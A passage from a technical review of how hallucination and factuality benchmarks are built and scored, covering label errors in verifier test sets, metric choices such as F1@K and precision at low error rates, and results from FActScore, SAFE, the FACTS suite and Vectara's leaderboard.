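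In the first round, the two readers agreed on only 52.4% of the examples. These were the most doubtful cases in the collection, so agreement on ordinary claims should be much higher.

Seo and colleagues sorted the ambiguous examples into four kinds, with a few left over.

| Kind of ambiguity | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | The document gives only part of a name, and the claim gives the full name |
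| Linguistic | 29.6% | A word or sentence in the claim has more than one reasonable meaning |
| Knowledge | 20.1% | The document refers to the "Red Devils", and the reader has to know that this is Manchester United |
| Numerical | 10.1% | The document gives 1000.3 and the claim gives 1000 |
| Other | 2.5% | – |

In the knowledge cases, whether the document supports the claim depends on what the guidelines expect a reader to know, as in the example of the chemist who can infer that FeSO4·7H2O is green.

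The researchers corrected the 117 wrong labels and moved the 159 ambiguous examples to a separate set called GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 examples form ClearFacts. The table shows how the cleaning changed the macro-F1 scores and ranks of the top six verifiers. None of the six had worked examples in its prompt.

| Verifier | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
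| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth. Anyone choosing a verifier from the original scores would have concluded that a 7-billion-parameter model was better than o1.

However, the procedure favours general language models. It re-examined a label only when at least one of four such models gave a different verdict, so every correction changed a label to match a general model's verdict. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the comparison, but similar models probably give many of the same verdicts. People confirmed each correction, so the new labels are probably right. But the method can't find a wrong label that matches all four models' verdicts, and correcting such labels would lower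 the general models' scores.

The selection also explains the strange results on GrayFacts, where o1 had a macro-F1 of 9.4 and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5, both far below chance. GrayFacts consists of examples on which a language model had contradicted the original label, so other language models tend to contradict it too. o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 85.3% of ClearFacts but only 69.2% of GrayFacts, which is better evidence than these scores that the GrayFacts examples are hard to judge.

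Seo and colleagues warn against applying their 16% rate of wrong or ambiguous labels to the original benchmarks, because they filtered and balanced the examples first and inspected fewer than 20% of them. The rate also varied between datasets. In their sample from AggreFact-CNN, at most 21 of the 47 claims labelled unsupported kept that label. GauntletScore has its largest lead on this dataset, so part of that lead may come from how the system handles doubtful labels.

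Wrong labels do the most harm when unsupported claims are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported. Annotators label all 50 correctly but also mark 2% of the supported claims (19 of 950) as unsupported, so the test set has 69 claims labeled unsupported. A perfect verifier would reject the 50 that are actually unsupported and accept the other 19, so it would appear to catch only 72% of unsupported claims and have a balanced accuracy of 86%.

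Much of the difficulty of ExpertQA probably comes from unclear claims and labels. The leading systems all score between 59% and 61% on the full dataset, while most verifiers had a macro-F1 between about 73 and 84 on Seo and colleagues' filtered and cleaned sample from it. These scores are not directly comparable, because the two measures differ and the cleaning removed hard cases along with bad ones.

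### Worked examples and multi-step training data

Seo and colleagues also tested whether examples in the prompt help a language model verify claims. They wrote nine, three each for "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory", and gave the same nine to every model. Eleven of the 12 models improved. On ClearFacts, GPT-4o rose from 83.3 to 87.3, Llama 3.1 8B from 67.2 to 73.9, and o1 from 85.4 to 88.7, the best result in the study. The choice of examples hardly mattered, as GPT-4o scored between 86.4 and 87.4 with four other sets of nine.

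The examples seem to work partly by showing the model how strict to be. o1 accepted about 86% of the ambiguous claims in GrayFacts without examples and about 60% with them. GPT-4o's acceptance rate changed by almost the same amount. A short instruction such as "decide whether the document supports the claim" doesn't specify whether 1000 is close enough to 1000.3, and examples are an easy way to settle such questions. A comparison between a trained verifier and a general model is therefore unfair if the general model gets no examples.

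Small verifiers can also gain from better training data. Trained with only the entailment dataset ANLI, ClearCheck scored 81.1 overall on ClearFacts. Adding the generated multi-step claims, which also raised its score on CoverBench, brought this to 83.8. Its score rose from 75.6 to 81.0 on HoVer, but only from 80.8 to 81.1 on the LLM-AggreFact examples, which rarely need several steps.

ClearCheck learned to give its verdict either with written reasoning or alone, and scored 83.8 both ways. A version trained to give only the verdict scored 80.9. So learning to write the reasoning improved the model even when it later left the reasoning out. A developer could therefore train a model with reasoning and then run it with the verdict alone, which takes less compute.

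### What kinds of reasoning the claims require

A benchmark with correct labels can still test only some of the skills a verifier needs. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, analysed 24,100 explanations that GPT-4o mini gave for its verdicts on LLM-AggreFact's development examples. They had kept only explanations whose verdict matched the human label, the same filter used for ThinknCheck's training data. They read 1,000 of these explanations and identified six kinds of reasoning.

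| Kind of reasoning | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct matching | The document contains the claim's sentence word for word |
| Implication | A customer's praise for the shrimp suggests that it was fresh |
| Noticing an absence | A document about measuring a star's temperature doesn't mention its mass |
| Combining information | Several bad reviews together support a claim that the food is poor |
| Comparing scope | The document covers one of the three physical laws in the claim |
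| Checking steps | Each ingredient in a cooking instruction appears in the recipe |

Direct matching was by far the most common. Combining information was much rarer overall, although about half of the AggreFact-CNN examples needed it. Checking steps was rarest, needed in only about 0.9% of examples even in RAGTruth, where it was most common. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that a high score mainly shows that a verifier can find the relevant passage and compare it with the claim.

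The exact share for direct matching is hard to give because the paper counts 27,988 instances, more than the number of explanations, so an explanation may have counted more than once. Some of the differences between datasets reflect their labels. Over 70% of the FactCheck-GPT examples involved noticing an absence, and under 1% of those from AggreFact-CNN did, but 76% of FactCheck-GPT's test claims are unsupported, compared with 10% of AggreFact-CNN's.

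The larger problem is that the researchers discarded about 6,300 examples because GPT-4o mini's answer differed from the label. Some of these labels were probably wrong or debatable, as in Seo and colleagues' study. Others must have been correct labels on claims that GPT-4o mini got wrong, and a small model is more likely to fail when it has to combine several sentences or calculate something than when it has to match one sentence. Discarding these cases makes the benchmark look simpler than it is, and the reported shares of the rarer kinds are probably too low. Direct matching probably still dominates, since the discarded examples are only 21% of the total.

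Rao and Callison-Burch also trained a 1-billion-parameter verifier on the explanations and sorted its errors in three fields.

| Field | Most common error | Second most common |
|---|---|---|
| General claims (LLM-AggreFact) | Accepting a claim because its words overlap with the document (5.3% of all examples) | Failing to combine sentences (4.6% of all examples) |
| Science (SciFact) | Rejecting a claim unless the document states every detail (41.4% of errors) | Misreading negation or time (32.8% of errors) |
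| Mathematics | Calculating wrongly (43.2% of errors) | Rejecting a claim unless the document states every detail (25.0% of errors) |

The verifier was too lenient on general claims and too strict on scientific ones, so raising its threshold would reduce its most common error on general claims but increase its most common error on scientific claims. It rejected one supported scientific claim, about the 1,000 Genomes Project, because the document didn't mention the number of genomes. A larger model might make different errors, but this result is a good reason to test a verifier separately in each field where someone plans to use it.

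An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. The small verifier correctly accepted the claim that water boils at 100°C when the document gave the boiling point as 212°F. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had rejected the same claim. But the small verifier's explanation first equated 100°C with 100°F before giving the correct conversion.

### Scores for answers, claims and marked words

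Some benchmarks label whole answers, some label individual claims, and some mark the unsupported words. Belikova and Rykov argue that scores from these three types can't be compared, even when all the scores are called an "F1 score for hallucination detection".

A verifier might check an answer with ten claims, one of them wrong, and flag both the wrong claim and a correct one. The verifier is completely right if the benchmark scores only whether it detects an error somewhere in the answer, but only half of its flags are correct if the benchmark scores individual claims.

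A verifier can also perform well on individual claims but be nearly useless for deciding which answers are free of errors. If it correctly accepts 90% of supported claims and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one claim in about 65% of fully supported ten-claim answers (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Claim scores also depend on how the splitter divides an answer into claims. A program can derive a verdict on the answer from verdicts on its claims, but not the reverse.

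Marked words are harder still to compare, because people mark the same error differently. Suppose an answer contains "The plant closed in 2020" and the correct year is 2021. One annotator marks "2020" and another marks "closed in 2020". If a detector marks "2020" and the test uses the second annotator's version, its score depends on the measure:

- Exact matching gives 0, because the two phrases differ.
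- Character F1 gives 0.44. All 4 characters that the detector marked are in the reference, but the reference has 14.
- Span Coverage F1, a measure that Belikova and Rykov propose, gives 1, because the detector's phrase lies inside the annotator's.

In one illustration, a single prediction scores from 0.27 to 1.00 depending on whether the test counts characters, words, names or sentences.

Belikova and Rykov tested the measures on 154 answers, each marked by several people. They treated one person's marks as the prediction and compared them with everything the others had marked. The average score was 0.07 with exact matching, 0.57 with character F1 and 0.75 with the new measure, Span Coverage F1. However, a detector that marks just one character inside each error gets a perfect Span Coverage F1 score, even though it finds only 3% of the marked text. They therefore recommend reporting Span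 Coverage F1 together with a measure of overlap.

The error rate in a test set depends heavily on whether each example is a whole answer or a single claim. In RAGTruth, 43% of whole answers contain an error. In LLM-AggreFact, where each example is a single claim, 8% of the claims from RAGTruth are unsupported. The two figures don't cover exactly the same examples, but most of the difference arises because one bad phrase is enough for a whole answer to count as containing an error.

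### When unsupported claims are rare

Balanced accuracy gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, however many there are of each. This makes it good for comparing verifiers, but it doesn't measure how often the claims a verifier flags are actually unsupported.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and that a verifier correctly classifies 90% of both the supported and the unsupported claims. Its balanced accuracy is 90%.

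| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the verifier's 140 flags are correct, or 32%. The verifier is still useful, because a reviewer can find 45 of the 50 unsupported claims by reading 140 claims instead of 1,000. Only 5 of the 860 accepted claims are unsupported. But a program that deleted every flagged claim would delete about two supported claims for each unsupported one.

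In general, let u be the share of claims that are unsupported, c the share of these that the verifier catches, and k the share of supported claims that it accepts. Then:

Share of flags that are correct = uc / [uc + (1 − u)(1 − k)]

For the same verifier, the share of correct flags falls quickly as errors become rarer.

| Unsupported claims | Flags per 1,000 claims | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|
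| 50% | 500 | 90% |
| 20% | 260 | 69% |
| 5% | 140 | 32% |
| 1% | 108 | 8% |

As language models make fewer unsupported claims, a larger share of an unchanged verifier's flags are false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct when 5% of claims are unsupported, the verifier in the example would have to accept about 95% of supported claims instead of 90%.

The RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact is a real case of this kind, where 1,269 of the 16,371 claims are unsupported. The table uses the rates Hobbs and Hinson report for GauntletScore and for one of its two decision models used on its own.

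| | GauntletScore | Decision model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 87.8% | 85.8% |
| Unsupported claims caught | about 1,152 | about 1,001 |
| Supported claims flagged | about 2,280 | about 1,102 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 34% | 48% |

GauntletScore has the higher balanced accuracy, but two thirds of its flags are false alarms. It catches about 150 more errors and raises almost 1,200 more false alarms, or about eight for each extra error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is, and can't be decided from balanced accuracy or any other single score. A test report should separately give the share of errors caught and the share of supported claims wrongly flagged, along with the share of unsupported claims in the material.

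### Building a test set

A public benchmark can narrow the choice of verifiers, but a developer also needs a test on claims like those the verifier will judge. The best source of these claims is the developer's own system, with its real questions, documents and splitter. Inserting errors can also help check for particular weaknesses. For example, a developer can change one number in each of 50 supported claims and count how many changes the verifier detects. The developer should keep these results separate from the main score.

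The number of unsupported claims usually limits what a test can show. If a verifier catches a share p of n unsupported claims, the margin of error at 95% confidence is roughly:

Margin = 1.96 × √[p(1 − p) / n]

For each number of unsupported claims, the table gives the margin of error for a verifier that catches 80% of them, and how many claims someone would have to label to find that many if 5% are unsupported.

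| Unsupported claims in the test | Margin of error | Claims to label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±11 points | 1,000 |
| 100 | ±8 points | 2,000 |
| 200 | ±6 points | 4,000 |
| 400 | ±4 points | 8,000 |

About 200 claims of each kind is a reasonable minimum for a test meant to detect large differences. Claims from the same answer tend to share errors, so it's better to take a few claims from each of many answers. Two verifiers being compared should judge the same claims, so that neither gets an easier set.

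Labelling 4,000 claims to find 200 errors is a lot of work. Running several different verifiers on a large pool and labelling mainly the claims that at least one of them flags requires less labelling. The sample must also include some randomly chosen claims that all the verifiers accepted, or the test will contain only errors that existing verifiers can find. Each group's results must then be weighted by the group's share of the pool.

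The estimated share of errors a verifier catches depends heavily on how many unsupported claims it accepts. In the example with 140 flags, if a developer labels 200 of the 860 accepted claims and finds one unsupported, the best estimate is that about 4 of the 860 are unsupported, so the verifier catches roughly 91% of errors. But one in 200 is also compatible with as many as 24 in 860, in which case the verifier catches only about 65%.

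Two people should label every claim without seeing each other's answers or the verifier's verdict, and a third should settle disagreements. RAGTruth (Niu et al.) used a similar process, and its two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of marked phrases. When one label is very common, high agreement means little because people often agree by chance. If two people each labelled 95% of claims "supported" at random, they would agree on 90.5% (0.95² + 0.05²). In RAGTruth, where 43% of answers contain an error, chance agreement on answers would be only about 51%, so 91.8% is a strong result. Labelling 400 claims at four minutes each would take two people about 53 hours in total.

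The annotators also need a third label, "ambiguous", for claims on which careful readers could reasonably disagree. This is separate from "not enough information", which is a definite verdict. Without the label, annotators have to guess, and the test counts a verifier's answer as wrong if it differs from their guess. Written rules can reduce the number of ambiguous claims. They should start with the four kinds of ambiguity that Seo and colleagues found, which concern partial names, words with several meanings, the knowledge a reader may use, and how much rounding is acceptable.

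Other datasets offer finer labels for the same purpose. FaithBench separates "questionable" and "benign" additions from unwanted ones. RAGTruth labels a statement unsupported even if it may be true, such as an unfounded remark that a restaurant takes credit cards. It also tags such statements so that users with a looser standard can exclude them. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend a "partial support" label.

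Ambiguous claims shouldn't count towards the main score, but the developer should keep them and report how many the verifier accepts. They will also occur in real use, and a verifier that accepts 86% of them will give very different results on users' documents from one that accepts 60%.

Once the labels are complete, language models can help find mistakes in them. The annotators should recheck every claim where several models disagree with the label. They should also recheck a random sample of the other claims, because otherwise they would only make corrections that favour the models.

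The developer should then divide the claims into two parts, one for choosing the prompt and threshold and one for the final test. All claims from the same question should go in the same part. *MiniCheck* divided several of its datasets this way. Hobbs and Hinson fixed their system before running the test claims, and ran each claim only once. Their system scored 80.1% on the examples they used to develop it, 79.3% on fresh development examples and 79.5% on the final test, so it did less than a percentage point better on familiar examples. The gap can be much larger when the test set has a few hundred claims instead of thousands.

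A test set also goes out of date. When the developer replaces the model that writes the answers, the kinds and frequency of errors may change, so it's worth labelling a random sample of the new model's claims before relying on the old figures.

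## From verdicts to a factuality score

A factuality score combines the verdicts on many claims into one number for a model. The simplest is factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. If a verifier accepts 18 of the 20 claims in an answer, the answer's factual precision is 90%. This score depends on the splitter, the evidence and the verifier as well as on the model that wrote the answer.

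Short-answer tests don't need claim verification. SimpleQA, which OpenAI introduced in 2024, asks factual questions that each have one short right answer. A language model grades each reply against that answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. This works well for a date or a name, but nobody can write a complete reference answer for a biography, so longer answers have to be scored on their claims.

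### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the score for one answer as:

f(answer) = claims that the source supports / all claims in the answer

A model's FActScore is the average of f over the prompts it doesn't refuse to answer. The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies checked against Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same three assumptions.

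They first computed the score by hand:

1. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, from famous to obscure, and asked each model for a biography.
2. They removed replies in which the model declined to answer.
3. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, split each biography into claims, and annotators corrected the split.
4. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request.

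This cost $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the model. ChatGPT scored 58.3% overall, but its score fell from 80% for the most widely mentioned people to 16% for the least mentioned.

Irrelevant claims lower the score even if they are true. PerplexityAI, which searched the web, scored 71.5%, partly because it copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would have been about 85%.

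Min and colleagues then replaced the annotators with a verifier that retrieves Wikipedia passages and prompts a language model to label each claim true or false. One version accepts a claim only if a separate model, which predicts missing words from Wikipedia text, also gives the claim's words a high probability. The table compares the verifier's scores with the annotators'.

| Verdicts from | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
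|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT with retrieved passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Llama 7B with retrieved passages | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
| Llama 7B with the word check added | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| A coin flip for each claim | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than Llama with the word check, but it overestimated the scores because most of its mistakes were accepting claims it should have rejected. Llama with the word check wrongly accepted some claims and wrongly rejected others, and these mistakes largely cancelled out for two of the three models being scored. A score close to the human one is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right. For InstructGPT, even deciding each verdict by coin flip gave a score within 7.5 points of the human one, closer than Llama without the word check.

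*FActScore* reports an error of less than 2 points, but only with the best verifier for each model. Someone scoring a new model can't tell which verifier is best without human labels. Min and colleagues recommend trying both leading versions and reporting how well they agree.

### SAFE and the dispute over its accuracy

FActScore checks each claim against a single Wikipedia page, so it can reject true claims that the page doesn't cover. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty that correctly states that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page doesn't name the director, but the film's page does.

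Google DeepMind's SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, replaced the page with Google Search in 2024. For each answer, a language model takes these steps:

1. It splits the answer into claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. It discards claims that are irrelevant to the question.
4. It writes a search query and reads the results, by default five times per claim.
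5. It decides whether the results support the claim.

The same project produced LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics that GPT-4 wrote to elicit long answers, according to DailyAI. The standard test adds an instruction to give as many details and examples as possible.

DeepMind's researchers compared SAFE with crowd workers on about 16,000 claims. The two agreed on 72% of the claims, and SAFE was right in 76 of a sample of 100 disagreements. It also cost about a twentieth as much. The researchers called this "superhuman" performance. In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "superhuman" might only mean better than an underpaid crowd worker, not better than a professional fact-checker.

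The figures support his objection. If the 100 disagreements were typical, the crowd workers were wrong on at least 21% of the claims (0.28 × 0.76) and SAFE on at least 7% (0.28 × 0.24). Both error rates would be higher if SAFE and the workers also got some of the same claims wrong. SAFE did better than these workers, but they made too many mistakes to be a good standard for "superhuman" performance.

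Zhao and colleagues used a more careful human baseline. Three annotators with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and the majority label counted as correct. The study also introduced BAFE, which checks a Wikipedia page first and runs one Google search only if the page doesn't support the claim.

| Scorer | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
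| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 0.7 minutes |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 28.7 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7.2 minutes |

More searching didn't produce better verdicts. SAFE's five searches often returned the same pages, and the extra snippets sometimes misled the model. BAFE's advantage may be smaller on other subjects, because everyone in this test had a Wikipedia page. BAFE also gives an unsupported claim two chances to pass.

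To save money, *FactAlign* (2024) replaced Google with Wikipedia as SAFE's evidence source. The new version's counts correlated with the original's at 0.93 for supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The counts therefore tend to rise and fall together, but the two versions may still give different scores, since one could count twice as many unsupported claims on every answer and the correlation would still be perfect.

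### Length and F1@K

A model can raise its factual precision by writing less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of things such as viruses, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

One possible explanation, suggested by Min and colleagues, is that early mistakes cause later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues changed a fact in the first sentence, such as a birth date, and had the model continue. The precision of the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the rest of the biography was no worse. Precision also fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it covered several. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model first states the facts it recalls most reliably and then has to use less certain ones.

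The longer biographies still contain more correct information. LongFact's measure, F1@K, therefore combines precision with a form of recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer should contain, so the measure sets a target of K supported claims. Let S be the number of supported claims and n the total number of claims:

- Precision = S / n
- Recall at K = S / K, or 1 if S is greater than K
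- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S is 0

For an answer that hasn't passed the target, this simplifies to 2S / (n + K). The table compares two answers at two targets.

| Answer | Precision | Recall at 30 | F1@30 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 claims supported | 90% | 60% | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 30 of 40 claims supported | 75% | 100% | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The longer answer contains ten unsupported claims and the shorter one contains two, yet the longer answer scores higher with K = 30 and lower with K = 20. The choice of K sets the trade-off between detail and errors, and no fact about the answers determines which trade-off is right.

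F1@K also rewards guessing when an answer has fewer than K supported claims. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than S / (n + K), which is half the current score. The shorter answer scores 0.72 at K = 30, so adding any claim with more than a 36% chance of being supported raises its expected score. If the model adds ten claims and the evidence supports only four, the score rises to 0.73 while the number of unsupported claims goes from two to eight. Once an answer has K supported claims, adding more raises the score only if it raises precision.

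A model's score can depend heavily on K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on LongFact with K = 64 and 66.4 with K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but scored 73.5 at K = 64 because it wrote fewer supported claims.

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims its splitter extracts from answers in each dataset. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) objects that this is not a real upper limit on what an answer could contain, and that recall can exceed 1 without a cap. The study reports precision and the number of supported claims separately, along with a helpfulness rating. This avoids choosing K, but readers must decide which model is better when one is more precise and the other more detailed.

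Counting claims also can't show whether an answer leaves out important facts. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is almost entirely accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses this by retrieving documents about the question, extracting a list of reference facts from them and measuring how many the answer covers. The result depends on the retrieved documents, so a poor search can make a good answer look incomplete.

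A factuality score also depends on how results are averaged. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates precision for each answer and then averages across answers, as FActScore does. If one answer has 1 of 2 claims supported and another has 30 of 40, this method gives 62.5%, while pooling all 42 claims gives 74%.

### The FACTS suite

FActScore and SAFE each measure one kind of factuality. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines four tests into a suite, which Google DeepMind launched in December 2025. The overall FACTS score is a model's average accuracy across the four tests.

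| Part | Prompts | Where the facts come from | When an answer counts as accurate | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 1,719 | A supplied document | It addresses the request and the document supports every claim | Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 |
| Parametric | 2,104 | The model's memory | It matches the reference answer | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Search | 1,884 | Web search | It matches the reference answer | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
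| Multimodal | 1,522 | An image and the model's memory | It covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing | An automated judge |

Only the grounding part checks claims against a source document. The memory and search parts use reference answers, as SimpleQA does. The image part falls in between, because people write a list of facts for each question and the judge checks a free-form answer against it. Kaggle, the Google-owned competition site, runs the tests and keeps some prompts private so developers can't train on them.

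#### Grounding and evasive answers

The grounding prompts come from an earlier version of the test, introduced in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a summary or a comparison, and an instruction to use only the document. One unsupported claim makes the whole answer count as inaccurate, so the score is much stricter than factual precision.

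This rule favours answers that contain almost no information. If a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, a model could reply that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. The document supports this reply, but the reply doesn't answer the question. The judges therefore also decide whether an answer addresses the request, and an answer that fails this eligibility check counts as inaccurate.

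In the original test, an answer failed only if all three judges rejected it. This check lowered scores by 1 to 5 points and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. It probably missed many evasive answers. On 450 answers with human labels, the judges had macro-F1 scores of 55 to 61, while a coin flip would have scored about 49.

#### How the researchers chose the grounding judges

Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompts with each of three judge models and compared the verdicts with human labels on 402 answers. The verdicts depended heavily on the prompt. When GPT-4o gave a single verdict on the whole answer, it accepted 94% of the answers that people had labelled as ungrounded. When it had to label every sentence and quote the supporting passage, it accepted only 32% of them, but the share of grounded answers it rejected rose from 1% to 17%.

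Judges also scored answers from their own model about 3 points higher on average. Using judges from several developers reduces the effect of this preference on the rankings.

For the 2025 suite, Cheng and colleagues tested newer judges on 320 answers, 252 of which people had labelled grounded and 68 ungrounded. They selected Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, which had the highest macro-F1 scores, about 65 each. The table gives counts calculated from the published precision and recall. The last column shows the score each judge would have given these answers before the eligibility check. The three older judges used the older prompt.

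| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught | Grounded answers rejected | Score given |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 of 68 | 0 of 252 | 79% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (old) | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o (old) | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (new) | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5 (new) | 46 | 69 | 64% |

The old judges would have given these answers an average of 86%, and the new ones 70%, so scores from the two versions of the test are not comparable, even though the prompts are the same. The new judges catch far more errors, but they still miss many and reject a lot of sound answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is close to the human one only because the errors it misses and the sound answers it rejects nearly cancel out.

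#### Memory

The memory questions are about single facts that appear in Wikipedia, such as the boiling point of triphosgene. Gemini 2.5 Pro with search proposed the answers, and three people checked each one. The researchers kept only questions that five open models all failed to answer from memory, so the scores are much lower than they would be on ordinary questions.

Because a model can decline to answer, accuracy alone doesn't describe its behaviour. Attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly.

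| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Wrong | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 22.2% | 77.6% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 41.1% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 31.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 49.6% |

OpenAI's o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5, but its rate of wrong answers was 10 percentage points higher. GPT-5 mini gave the fewest wrong answers of the 15 models tested, yet it ranked second to last on accuracy. Ranking models by accuracy encourages guessing because a wrong answer scores the same as declining to answer.

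The judge averages three grades from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since Gemini models are also among those ranked, Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that included o3 and Grok 4, and the rankings stayed the same. Matching a short answer to a reference also leaves less room for a judge's preferences than deciding whether a document supports a long answer.

#### Search and images

The search questions usually require several steps. For example, to find the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*, the model has to identify the creator, find his films and compare their dates. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so that differences between search tools don't affect the scores. Three people confirmed that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years.

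For the image questions, annotators list essential facts and useful extra ones. In one example, the user asks which locomotive is pictured and when it was introduced. The model identifies the locomotive correctly but gives the wrong year, so its answer covers one of the two essential facts and contradicts the other.

The image judge makes errors in both of its verdicts, with a macro-F1 of 72 for coverage and 78 for contradictions. Human annotators agreed with only 63% of the contradictions it reported, so some of the low image scores come from false alarms.

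### Grounding and memory give different rankings

The table shows accuracy for eight of the 15 models in the December 2025 results.

| Model | Grounding | Memory | Search | Images | FACTS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% | 46.1% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% | 46.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% | 25.7% | 53.6% |
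| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 74.8% | 39.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 60.0% | 41.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | 16.0% | 67.9% | 41.5% | 45.9% |

Among all 15 models, o3 ranked 4th on memory and 14th on grounding, while Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked 9th on memory and 2nd on grounding. The correlation between the two rankings is only 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. A memory test is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to summarise contracts, and the average of the four parts is little better.

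A newer model can also improve on one part and get worse on another. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on memory and 5 points lower on grounding.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the table doesn't show how the models in use in late 2026 compare. The leaderboard continues to add new models. In March 2026, the newsletter The Aggregate Digest reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest score on the image test, 46.86%, among the 21 models tested by then.

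### Vectara's leaderboard

The AI company Vectara runs a narrower test of faithfulness. Each model summarises a private set of articles, and Vectara's own trained verifier, HHEM, gives every summary a score from 0 to 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination and reports the share of such summaries as the model's hallucination rate. The test is easy to repeat for new models, but its results all depend on one verifier and one threshold.

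FaithJudge, which shows human annotations of other models' errors on the same article to an LLM judge, has a separate leaderboard. The results in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) include three models that Cheng and colleagues also tested.

| Model | Hallucination rate, FaithJudge | Inaccurate answers, FACTS Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 25.8% |
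| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% | 54.4% |

GPT-4.1 ranks last on both tests, but failure rates are about four to five times as high on FACTS Grounding. The tests use different documents, requests and judges, and FACTS also penalises evasive answers. Saying that a model "hallucinates 6% of the time" therefore means little without naming the test.

### How verifier errors change the score

A verifier's mistakes can move a score in either direction. Let P be the true factual precision, k the share of supported claims that the verifier accepts and c the share of unsupported claims that it catches. Then:

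Reported precision = P × k + (1 − P) × (1 − c)

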